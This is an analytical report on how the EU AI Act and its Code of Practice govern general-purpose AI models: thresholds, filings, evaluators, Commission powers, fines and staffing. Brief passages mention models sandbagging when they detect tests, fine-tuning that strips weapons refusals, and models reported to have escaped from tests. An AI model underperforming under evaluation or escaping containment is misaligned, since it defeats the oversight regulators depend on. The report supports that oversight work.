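Many companies take an existing model and train it further. In early 2025, the European Commission said that when such a company should itself become a provider was a "difficult question", because so many businesses do this. It decided that a company becomes a provider if its further training uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. Even then, according to the Commission, the company's general documentation only has to cover the changes and the new training data.

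While drafting its guidelines, the Commission loosened the rule for when a company that modifies a systemic-risk model becomes a provider. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, described a draft that set the limit at a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, regardless of the original model's compute. The AI Office assumed at the time that no existing modification was that large. In the final guidelines, the limit is a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, another company can use up to 10^26 FLOP to modify it without becoming a provider. That is thirty times the draft limit and ten times the amount that would require notification for a new model.

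The rule spares thousands of small businesses from duties that make little sense for them. But it is a poor measure of danger, because a small change to a model can matter a great deal. Suppose a group takes a downloadable model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and uses 10^21 FLOP to train away its refusals to help with weapons. The group would have used only 1/20,000 of the compute needed to reach the limit, so it would not have to tell the Office anything, even though its version might be far more dangerous than the original.

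The original provider must assess the risks of its own model. The European Commission notes that safeguards are easier to remove once a model is open-source, and that providers may therefore need to address systemic risks before an open-source release. The Office might learn from the provider that others could remove the safeguards, but not who has done so.

### Open-weight models from outside the EU

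An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Lighter rules apply if the model is not in the systemic-risk class, its licence is free and open-source, and its developer publishes the required information and does not charge for the model. The developer then does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities. According to the European Commission, a developer based outside the EU also does not have to appoint a representative there.

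The Office would receive no notification of a capable model of this kind trained with, say, 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and would have no documentation to request and no contact person inside the EU. The exemption would not normally cover a model whose licence forbids commercial use, as some of ESM3's licences do.

Open weights also help supervisors, because the Office or any outside expert can download the model and test it without the developer's permission. If the tests reveal a systemic risk, the Commission can designate the model, which ends the exemptions. But by then the model is already public, and the developer cannot add safeguards to copies on other people's computers. The Commission has the best chance of acting before release if the threshold is low enough that developers must notify it about these models.

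### The review of the threshold

The Commission can amend the threshold through a delegated act, a secondary rule that it adopts itself but the European Parliament and the Council can block. Under Article 51, better algorithms or more efficient hardware can require a change, and the Commission must also add benchmarks and indicators when needed.

Most of the pressure has been to raise the threshold. In January 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reported that the French government wanted new thresholds and criteria by that August. In July, independent experts who had helped draft the risk-related parts of the Code of Practice also called for a higher compute threshold, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025).

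Supporters of changing the threshold have different motives. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a rebuttal mechanism. For experts worried about the most dangerous models, a higher threshold could let the Office concentrate on the most advanced models.

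A higher threshold would also end some of the early notices. If the Commission raised it to 10^26 FLOP, a company planning a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer have to notify the Commission. The Commission would have to find that model by other means and then designate it, so the quality of the designation process would matter more.

In early 2025 the Commission suggested that it could add further thresholds as well as adjust the existing one. A separate, lower threshold for biological models might catch the largest version of ESM3, but only if the Commission first accepted that such models are general-purpose. Another possible measure is a model's reach, which *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) examines for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Benchmarks would measure dangerous abilities more directly than compute,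 but before training a model, developers could supply only forecasts of its scores.

In February 2026, the Commission seemed to be prioritising the compute threshold over the qualitative criteria for designation. It had tentatively scheduled a delegated act for 2026 that might revise the threshold, and had postponed further work on the criteria, according to press coverage of an internal document summarised in Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) also reported the postponement in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. If the Commission raises the threshold before it returns to the criteria, more models will depend on a designation process that it has not developed further and, as far as is publicly known, has never used.

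By April, Bertuzzi found that the European Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The Commission is reviewing the threshold, but no delegated act changing it seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so 10^25 FLOP still applies. Parliament and the Council have at least three months to object to a delegated act, so a new figure is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

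## What must a developer file around the time of release?

The AI Act does not require a developer to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model, even one with systemic risk. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks and document its work, but it decides when to launch. Apart from the notification, what the AI Office sees before release depends mostly on the voluntary Code of Practice.

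### What the law requires

*Article 53* (European Commission edition) requires every provider to keep technical documentation of its model and hand it over "upon request". *Annex XI* (Future of Life Institute edition) lists the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture and number of parameters, its licence and release date, the training methods and the reasons for the main design choices, the sources of the training data, and the compute and energy used in training. The level of detail can vary with the model's size and risk.

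For a model with systemic risk, the provider must add a detailed description of how it evaluated the model and what it found. Where applicable, it must also describe its adversarial testing, any later fine-tuning, and how the software components around the model fit together.

Article 55 also requires providers to do safety work. According to the text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), the provider of such a model must evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use.

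A provider that did only this could finish its tests, judge the risk acceptable and launch the model without sending the Office the results. The Office would know from the notification that the model existed and could ask for the documentation, but it would have to ask before seeing any sign of a problem.

### The Safety and Security Framework

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which applies only to models with systemic risk, closes part of this gap. Signatories agree to send two documents without waiting for a request: a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how the company manages systemic risk in general, and a Model Report, which explains how it assessed a specific model.

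The Framework centers on risk tiers, levels of dangerous ability that the company defines in advance. For cyberattacks, one tier might be the ability to break into a small, poorly defended network without human help, and the next might be the ability to do the same to a well-defended one. The company must be able to measure the tiers, and at least one must lie above what the model can do now. The Framework sets out roughly which safeguards each tier would require and how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. It also covers who is responsible for these decisions, when the company runs quick tests during development, and whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed.

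The company also has to estimate when it will first have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, along with its assumptions. These forecasts could be very useful to the Office because they concern models that may not exist yet. But under the Code, the Office has to treat information about future plans as subject to change, so the company is not bound by its forecast.

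METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such a document could look like for an imaginary developer. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, based it mainly on the Code and partly on a California law on frontier AI.

The company must confirm its Framework, which means completing its own approval process for it, within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the Office access to an unredacted copy within five business days of confirmation. In the earlier worked example, the company had to notify the Commission a week before its 26-day training run. It would therefore have to confirm its Framework by about three weeks into the run, and the Office would have the document by about two days after pre-training ended. If the company notified the Commission only on day 29, after crossing the compute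 threshold, the Office might not have the document until day 64.

Companies must review their Frameworks at least every 12 months after release, and sooner if they have reason to think that the Framework is no longer adequate or that they are not following it. In the review, they record any departures from the Framework and the reasons for them. The Office receives updates to the Framework, with a log of the changes, but the Code does not commit companies to send the review itself, so the Office may have to ask before it learns of a departure.

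### The Model Report

The Model Report must cover four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The company adds any other systemic risks it identifies.

| Subject | What the company reports |
|---|---|
| The model | Its architecture, abilities and tendencies, training method and data, expected uses, the versions on offer, and the principles and instructions it should follow |
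| Reasons for proceeding | Why the company considers the risks acceptable, what would invalidate that judgement, and how it made the decision |
| Tests and risks | All test results that matter for systemic risk, the methods behind them, and estimates of how likely and how severe the harm could be |
| Safeguards | Measures against misuse and theft, and the limitations of the safety measures |
| Outside reports | Available reports by independent evaluators and security reviewers |
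| Next six months | How the company plans to develop the model further, and how future models may differ |
| Wider changes in risk | Discoveries that matter beyond this model, such as a much cheaper way of training |

The report must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model's full capabilities, after testers have tried to draw them out. This comparison shows how much safety depends on the safeguards. If a model could give substantial help with a biological attack and only a filter stops it from doing so, the Office can focus its questions on the filter.

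For each relevant evaluation, the company must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and many more if the Office asks. It must also supply any other record of the model's behaviour that is important for understanding a risk.

Signatories promise to go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. Otherwise they have to withhold or restrict the model, or add safeguards, and then assess the risks again. Each company judges the risks itself, using criteria it wrote, and the Code does not give the Office a say in the decision.

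The company must write the report before release and give the Office access to it by the time of release. It can redact the report only if national security law requires it. Because of that exception, the Office might not see the most important results if American developers test models on classified nuclear or biological material.

### Late reports and updates

A signatory can deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the Office thinks it is acting in good faith. The signatory must still send an interim report "without delay", with its reasons for proceeding and any wider changes in risk. The interim report can omit the full test results, the samples and the description of the safeguards. The public may therefore be using a model for up to three weeks while the Office has the company's argument that it is safe but lacks most of the evidence.

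After release, the company must update the report if it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code's examples include:

- One of the conditions that the company said would invalidate its reasoning has come about.
- The model has gained abilities through further training, new tools or more computation when it answers.
- People are using the model in substantially different ways, or companies are building it into different products.
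- The model or a similar one has caused a serious incident, or nearly did.
- Better testing methods suggest that the earlier assessment was wrong.

The company has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete such an update. Before releasing a deliberate change to the model, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report. But the delivery deadline is looser than for a new model, since the Office must receive the update within five business days of its confirmation, which can be after the changed model is released. The 15-day extension is also available for updates, apparently on top of the five days.

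All versions from one pre-training run count as one model. If a company releases a much stronger version under a new name, that version's safety documents might therefore count as an update to an existing report. The Office could then receive them a week after launch without the company missing a deadline.

For its most capable models, a company must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will be released in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one for every risk.

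The following timeline assumes a release on Monday, 1 March 2027, and ignores public holidays. The first two dates are based on the time the Code suggests for finding outside evaluators and running tests, and are not deadlines.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 January | The company opens a public call for evaluators, if it has none |
| 1 February | Evaluators start a 20-business-day test |
| 15 February | Last day to confirm the Framework, or earlier if four weeks have passed since notification |
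| 22 February | Last day for the Office to get access to a Framework confirmed on 15 February |
| Before 1 March | The company completes its full risk assessment and writes the Model Report |
| 1 March | The model goes on the market, and the Office gets the Model Report or an interim version |
| 22 March | Last day for a delayed Model Report |
| 1 September | Next regular report on one of the company's most capable models |
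| 1 March 2028 | Latest date for the company to review its Framework |
| 1 March 2037 | The company may discard its documentation from this date |

The Office could therefore receive the Framework only a week before release and the Model Report only on release day. A company can send either document sooner.

### Outside evaluators

Under the Code, independent external evaluators, as well as the developer, should test the model for each systemic risk as part of the assessment before release. They may not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and they must be free to reach their own conclusions. They also need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security.

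The developer chooses the evaluators and must explain its choice in the Model Report. It must also give them adequate access, information, time and computing resources. Depending on the test, access can cover the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning, and a version with few or no safeguards. That version is useful because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

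The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. The developer attaches any available reports to its Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators can also tell the Office directly what access and resources they had, which could reveal that a developer gave them too little time.

A developer can go without outside evaluators in two situations, one of which is when it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still found no qualified ones. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the missing evaluation in its report. This exception could become common for risks that few outsiders know how to test.

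The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no way for the new model to cause harm that differs substantially from the reference model's, and know of no other difference between the models that would materially raise the risk. A cheaper, smaller version of an existing model might qualify.

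The reference model can be one that has gone through the full process and whose Model Report the Office has received. It can also be any model that was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, provided that the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The Office may never have received a report on such a model. The exception is less worrying for the most advanced releases, since they should score well above models from mid-2025. It is riskier if a developer compares each new model with the last one, because several small gains can add up to a large one. The Code requires a safety margin for uncertainty but does not expressly limit such a chain of comparisons.

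Outside testing continues after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the same exception applies. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These evaluators could find problems that the first tests missed, but only once the model is already on the market.

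### Records that stay with the company

Signatories also keep records that the Office sees only on request. The Code's Transparency chapter provides a Model Documentation Form for the information that Annex XI requires of every provider. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the form covers the model's identity and release date, technical specifications, intended uses, training method, datasets, and energy and compute use.

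*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the drafters, gives the full text of the rules for using the form. The company must have the information ready at release and keep old versions until ten years after release. The Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, and may ask only for the items it strictly needs for its task at the time. This limit protects trade secrets but makes it harder for the Office to collect all companies' forms and look for anything unexpected.

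The safety chapter adds more detailed records on the model's architecture, tests and safeguards, which the company also keeps for ten years. The company must be able to show the Office its key decisions on risk and why it chose a particular method. If the Office used its formal powers to obtain these records in an investigation, it might learn that staff had objected to a release or that the company had considered a stricter test and rejected it.

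### Who has signed the Code

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code and one, xAI, that had signed only the safety chapter. The Commission does not explain the lower number there, but it warns that new signatures can take time to appear.

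| Position in September 2026 | Companies | What they file on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, IBM, Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta | Framework and Model Report, if they have a systemic-risk model |
| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI | Framework and Model Report, if it has a systemic-risk model |
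| Not on the list | Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others | An explanation of how they intend to comply |

Many of the companies in the first group are small and probably have no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter requires nothing of them for now. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters wrote that they had assumed only about five to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk rules. The list includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose models the drafters named as examples of the most advanced on the EU market.

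The Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, according to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The Commission also promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. Under the Code, adherence is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the law. xAI did not sign the chapters on transparency and copyright, so it has to show by other means that it meets its duties in those areas.

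Companies that have not signed the Code have the same legal duties as signatories. Under Article 55, in the version published by the law firm activeMind.legal, those that do not follow a European harmonised standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the European Commission to assess. The Commission expects them to file a report on how they intend to comply. But neither Article 53 nor Article 55 ties this report to a release date or requires the five samples, six-month plans or independent testers that the Code requires. If Meta released a new systemic-risk model, the Office might have to request the test results that a signatory would send by launch day.

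### How far the Office can rely on these reports

The company that writes a Model Report also chose the risk tiers, ran most of the tests it reports and picked the outside evaluators. The report can arrive when the launch is already under way, and by then the company may have announced the model and promised it to customers. To prevent a harmful release, the Office would then have to read a long technical document, find the weak point and persuade or order the company to stop, all within hours.

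The Code's reporting requirement is useful because it commits the company to specific statements that others can check. Suppose a company reports that its model cannot break into a protected network without help, and outside researchers show a month later that it can. The Office can compare the company's tests with the researchers', request more samples and ask why the results differ. A company that hid a bad result would also risk exposure through its own records or its evaluators. Because the Code is voluntary, the Commission could fine the company only for breaching the Act itself, for example by failing to evaluate the model properly.

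Five samples are enough to show what a test looked like, but they will often miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in 2% of test runs, five random samples have about a 10% chance of including at least one such run (1 − 0.98^5), while 200 samples have about a 98% chance. The Office therefore has good reason to use its right to ask for more samples, especially since it cannot tell from the report alone whether the company chose the original five at random.

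Penalties are also better at deterring lies than at preventing honest mistakes. A company may report its results faithfully and still underestimate a model because its testers used poor tools, or because the model detected the test and performed below its ability. Samwald and colleagues require state-of-the-art methods to reduce both problems. Independent evaluators probably help more than the threat of a fine, because they may try something the company did not.

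The Office also needs people to read the reports. In 2025 the drafters called for 100 staff in its AI Safety unit alone, and warned that following developments at the frontier of AI was "nobody's job". In May 2026 the Office had little more than 125 people across all six of its units, so the safety unit was probably still well short of 100. The Commission does not seem to have published how many Frameworks or Model Reports it has received, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the system works.

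The Code makes companies more accountable for what they report but does little to change when they report it. The Office's best written information about a coming model may be in the report on its predecessor, where the company has to describe its plans for the next six months. The Office could learn from a report filed in March roughly what to expect from a model due in August, early enough to ask about the tests before the company runs them.

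## What can the Commission demand, and can it check the answers?

A Model Report contains what the company chose to include, and companies that haven't signed the Code might not send one. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand missing information, test models itself and, if necessary, take them off the market.

### Requests for information

*Article 91* (European Commission edition) lets the Commission ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess whether the provider complies. For example, the Commission could ask for the full records of a test that a Model Report only summarises, or the minutes of the meeting where the provider approved a release.

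Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what information the Commission wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider or its representative in the EU must reply. A lawyer can send the answers, but the provider remains responsible for them. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work.

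Because the information must be necessary for assessing compliance, the Commission has to connect its questions to one of the provider's duties. This is easy for a model with systemic risk, since the provider must assess and reduce risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. It is harder for a model below the compute threshold. Whether the Commission should designate such a model as having systemic risk depends on the model's abilities and reach, but the provider could object that questions about these have nothing to do with compliance. The Commission could still demand the technical documentation, which covers the number of parameters and the training compute, but the provider of an exempt open-source model may not have this documentation.

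### Dialogue before demands

The Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting information, access to a model or corrective measures, but the provider cannot insist on this dialogue. Before an evaluation, the dialogue can cover the provider's internal tests, safeguards and other procedures for reducing systemic risk.

In practice the Office prefers talking to companies over sending formal requests. The European Commission planned to continue and, if anything, intensify its technical compliance dialogues after August 2026. Engineers can clear up a misunderstanding in an hour that might take weeks in writing, and companies may speak more openly when a conversation is not the first step towards a fine. But companies have a duty to reply only to formal requests, so a vague answer in a meeting probably carries less risk for them than the same answer to a request under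 Article 91.

### Testing the model

The Office can check a company's answers by evaluating the model. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, allows this in two situations. The Office can evaluate any general-purpose model to assess whether its provider complies, but only if the information from Article 91 requests is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate risks at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. In this second situation, it does not have to send written questions first.

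The distinction matters for a capable model trained with too little compute to require notification. Until the Commission designates the model, the Office can test it only to check compliance with the ordinary duties, and only after the documents prove inadequate. If the model is public, the Office can still use it like any other customer.

Before evaluating a model, the Office must consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states, but it does not need the Board's consent. The Commission can then request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and must give its reasons and a deadline.

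*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what such access can involve. The Commission adopted it on 20 July, and it entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. That was eight days after the powers themselves took effect. The Commission can ask for the model's weights (its trained parameters), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while the Commission's testers interact with the model. Access can include everything available to the provider's own employees.

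These types of access let testers check different claims. Suppose a company reports that its model would be little help to someone building a biological weapon. Through an ordinary API, testers may see only refusals, so they learn little about what the model can do. With the weights, they can train a copy to stop refusing and then measure its ability. Access to the hosting infrastructure could help them confirm that they are testing the same model and filters that customers use.

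The provider must also make sure that technical constraints do not materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. Testing an AI agent may take thousands of long runs, so a provider that allowed only a few requests per minute could otherwise make the test impractical.

The Commission can also require the provider to turn off any logging that could record the activity of the Commission's testers, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A company with access to the logs could work out what the Office suspects, or train the model to do well on the same questions. But companies also use logs to detect theft, so if outsiders handle the weights while logging is off, their own security has to be good enough to replace that protection.

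The regulation refers to "internal access" but does not expressly mention versions that the provider has never released. Employee-level access would often include them, but a provider could reply that the Commission may only ask for access to the model under evaluation. The Commission treats everything from one pre-training run as the same model, so an unreleased version from the same run as a public model would be part of the model under evaluation. The Commission would have a weaker case if the provider developed the version from a new run.

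Some answers are difficult to check by testing. Testers can count a model's parameters from its weights but cannot tell how many tokens the company trained it on, so they cannot calculate the training compute from the weights alone. They also cannot tell from the model whether managers read the safety results before approving a launch. The Office needs records to check such facts, and Articles 91 to 93 do not expressly let it search a company's offices or compel employees to give interviews. An employee who contradicts the company's account could therefore be valuable even when the Office has full access to the model.

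### Who carries out the tests

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, whereas under the Code of Practice the developer chooses the outside evaluators. The Commission can publish a call for experts and build a standing list from the applicants, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire experts through the EU's procurement procedures.

To judge whether an expert is independent, the European Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources; earlier appointments as an evaluator; and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must also declare their interests, keep business secrets and maintain adequate security. The provider can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the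 expert does not meet the criteria.

The rule on contracts could be awkward to apply because few organisations know how to test the most advanced models, and they often learn by working for the companies that build them. If the Commission excluded everyone with a recent contract, it might lose many of the best testers. The regulation requires the Commission to take such contracts into account but allows it to appoint the expert anyway.

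### Corrective measures

If the Commission finds a problem, *Article 93* (European Commission edition) allows it to request that a provider comply with its general duties, such as keeping documentation or appointing a representative. It can also request that the provider take measures to reduce a systemic risk, restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that does not comply with these requests can be fined.

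The Commission can require a company to reduce a risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level. The provision on restriction, withdrawal and recall has only the general condition that a measure must be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, these provisions require an evaluation before the Commission can demand a better filter, but not before it can take the model off the market. The difference may matter less in practice, because it would probably be hard to show that withdrawal was necessary without evidence of the same quality.

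A provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can then make the commitments binding and declare there are no further grounds for action. Both sides may prefer this to a long dispute. For example, a company could promise to limit a hacking feature to customers whose identity it has checked. The Office must understand the risk well enough to judge whether such a promise is adequate. The Commission can reopen a fining procedure it had closed if the company breaks its promise, if the company gave misleading information, or if the risks change significantly.

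### Fines

The maximum fine for ignoring a request for information is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Commentators disagree about this maximum, but the text of *Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, is clear. The same maximum applies if a provider breaches the Act, gives a misleading answer to a request, refuses access to its model, or fails to carry out a corrective measure. In every case, the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently.

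The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €100 million could pay up to €15 million, which is 15% of its turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

The single ceiling on fines is sensible because, if the ceiling were lower for refusing to answer, a provider that had skipped a safety test could stay silent and accept the smaller fine. Silence may still bring a smaller fine in practice, since the Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of each infringement and, without the documents, may be unable to prove that the provider skipped the test.

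A fine also does not force a company to hand anything over. Article 101 and the implementing regulation both mention periodic penalty payments, which normally grow until a company complies. But the sentence empowering the Commission to punish providers mentions only fines. A company could therefore contest a periodic penalty, and the Commission might have to rely on threatening another fine.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The provider can see the Commission's file after it receives the findings. The Commission normally has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Requests for information and other steps in the investigation restart this period, up to a total of ten years, or longer if the case is before the Court of Justice. The Court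 can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

### Stopping a release in an emergency

Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can issue temporary orders, called interim measures, before it opens a fining procedure. These can include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must find that the provider appears, at first sight, to have broken the Act.

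This is the Commission's clearest power to keep a model off the market, but it cannot use it just because a model is dangerous. Suppose a developer notifies the Commission on time, tests its model carefully and reports that the model can break into well-protected networks. The Commission would have to argue that the developer's safeguards are so weak that they breach its duty to reduce systemic risks. If the developer had never notified the Commission, a breach would be easier to establish, but the Office might not know about the model.

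A provider might also challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures. The Act authorises the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fining procedures, but Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures. The provider could argue that the Commission has used a procedural regulation to give itself a new power. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict or withdraw a model, and that an interim measure only makes this power effective in an emergency. This answer seems weaker for a model that is not yet on the market, because there is nothing to withdraw. The Commission does not seem to have ordered an interim measure, so no court has had to decide.

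### Using the powers before release

The Act does not say that the Commission must wait for a model's release before it asks questions or requests access. But Articles 91 and 92 refer to the "provider" of a "general-purpose AI model", and the Act's definition of such a model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption means it does not cover the testing of models. The question became practical in October 2026, when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over models that had escaped from tests.

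On the other hand, companies often have to notify the Commission before training, and the Commission expects them to assess systemic risks from the start of the large pre-training run. These duties would mean little if the Commission could not check compliance until after launch.

How strong that argument is depends on the power and on the company's other models:

| Power | Prospects before release |
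|---|---|
| Request for information | Good if the company already has a systemic-risk model on the EU market and the questions concern its general practices. Less certain if they concern one model still in training. |
| Evaluation | Reasonable for a new version from the same pre-training run as a released model. Doubtful for an entirely new model. |
| Risk reduction under Article 93 | Depends on an earlier evaluation, so the same doubts apply. |
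| Withdrawal or recall | None for a new model, since both require a model that is already on the market. |
| Interim measure | Possible under the regulation's wording, if the company appears to have broken the Act and the matter is urgent. |

The Commission's position is weakest against a company that is training its first model and has nothing on the EU market, because that company may not yet be a provider.

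Even if the law allows a check before release, the timing is tight. Suppose the company from the earlier example, which notified the Commission a week before a 26-day training run, plans to release the model on day 82, eight weeks after pre-training ends. The Office sends questions on the first day of the run and allows three weeks for the answers. It spends two weeks reading them and consulting the Board, then gives the company two weeks to provide access. Testing starts on day 49 and takes 20 business days, the minimum that the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations. The results arrive on day 77, five days before the launch.

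The Office could save time by investigating systemic risk directly, without waiting for written answers. If it consulted the Board during the training run and got access on day 26, it would finish by day 54, four weeks before release. But the company would still be fine-tuning the model during the test, and the released version might be more capable than the one tested. The Office would also have to decide to evaluate the model based only on a compute figure and perhaps the company's forecasts.

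Neither the Act nor the regulation fixes the length of these steps. The European Commission sets each deadline according to the circumstances and can extend it if the provider gives good reasons and the delay would not harm the investigation. A company that disputed every step could probably release its model before the steps were finished, unless the Commission was willing to use an interim measure.

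### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission first used Article 91 on 24 August 2026, but accounts differ on which companies it asked for information and what it asked about. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a spokesman who said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) also reports requests to dozens of companies.

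Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, draws on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology. She confirmed that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received questions about safety and security. The Commission had separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.

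Euractiv's account is more detailed and comes from the responsible commissioner. It also matches Mätzler's finding that the Office asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions. The spokesman's figure probably covers every company that received either kind of request. If so, far fewer than 30 companies had to explain how they protect dangerous models.

In its safety and security questions, the Commission asked how companies use cybersecurity and physical security to prevent people or an AI from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the scientific panel in October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

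Virkkunen said the Commission had not sent these questions to every provider because it had been in very close dialogue with some of them in the preceding months. A developer that received no request may therefore be one the Office knew best. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether the Commission had contacted them. Outsiders could not tell which companies had been open with the Office and which had given it reason to use its powers.

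The copyright requests went to developers that had not published the mandatory summary of their training data, or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The Office could already see that a summary was missing, so these requests mostly followed up on known gaps. They were not aimed at systemic risk, though the answers might reveal something about a model's abilities, for instance if they showed that it was trained on a large collection of biology papers.

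The security questions seem more useful for learning about future models because they mainly concern a company's general practices. A company with weak protection against theft is likely to have the same weakness when it trains its next model. The answers could also help the Office decide which company to look at more closely, but they would not reveal how capable the next model is unless a company volunteered that information.

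Accounts differ on what happens to a company that does not reply. According to Euractiv, the Commission sends a second request and can fine the company if it still does not answer. Article 101 does not mention a second request, so the Commission could apparently fine a company for ignoring the first. The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", which may explain the difference. Under EU competition law, companies do not have to answer a simple request but must answer one made by formal decision. Article 91 makes no such distinction, but the Commission may have chosen to give companies a second chance.

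As of early December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have published the answers or announced a fine under these rules or a formal evaluation under Article 92.

### Staff and outside help

All this information is useful only if the Office has people who can judge it. About 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in mid-2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Virkkunen had been asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce the rules for advanced models. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office.

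Another 38 staff were announced in July 2026. Even if they all worked on safety, the total would be about 78, still fewer than the 100 that the Code's safety-chapter drafters wanted in 2025.

Evaluations could quickly use up the Office's time. As a rough calculation, if five people spent 20 business days on each of the four risks that every Model Report must cover, one model would take 400 working days. Ten models a year would take 4,000 days, or about 18 people working full-time, nearly half of the mid-2026 safety staff. The remaining staff would have to read notifications and Model Reports, follow up on incidents, answer complaints and prepare legal decisions. The Office could test fewer models or concentrate on one risk, but would then have to rely on the companies for the rest.

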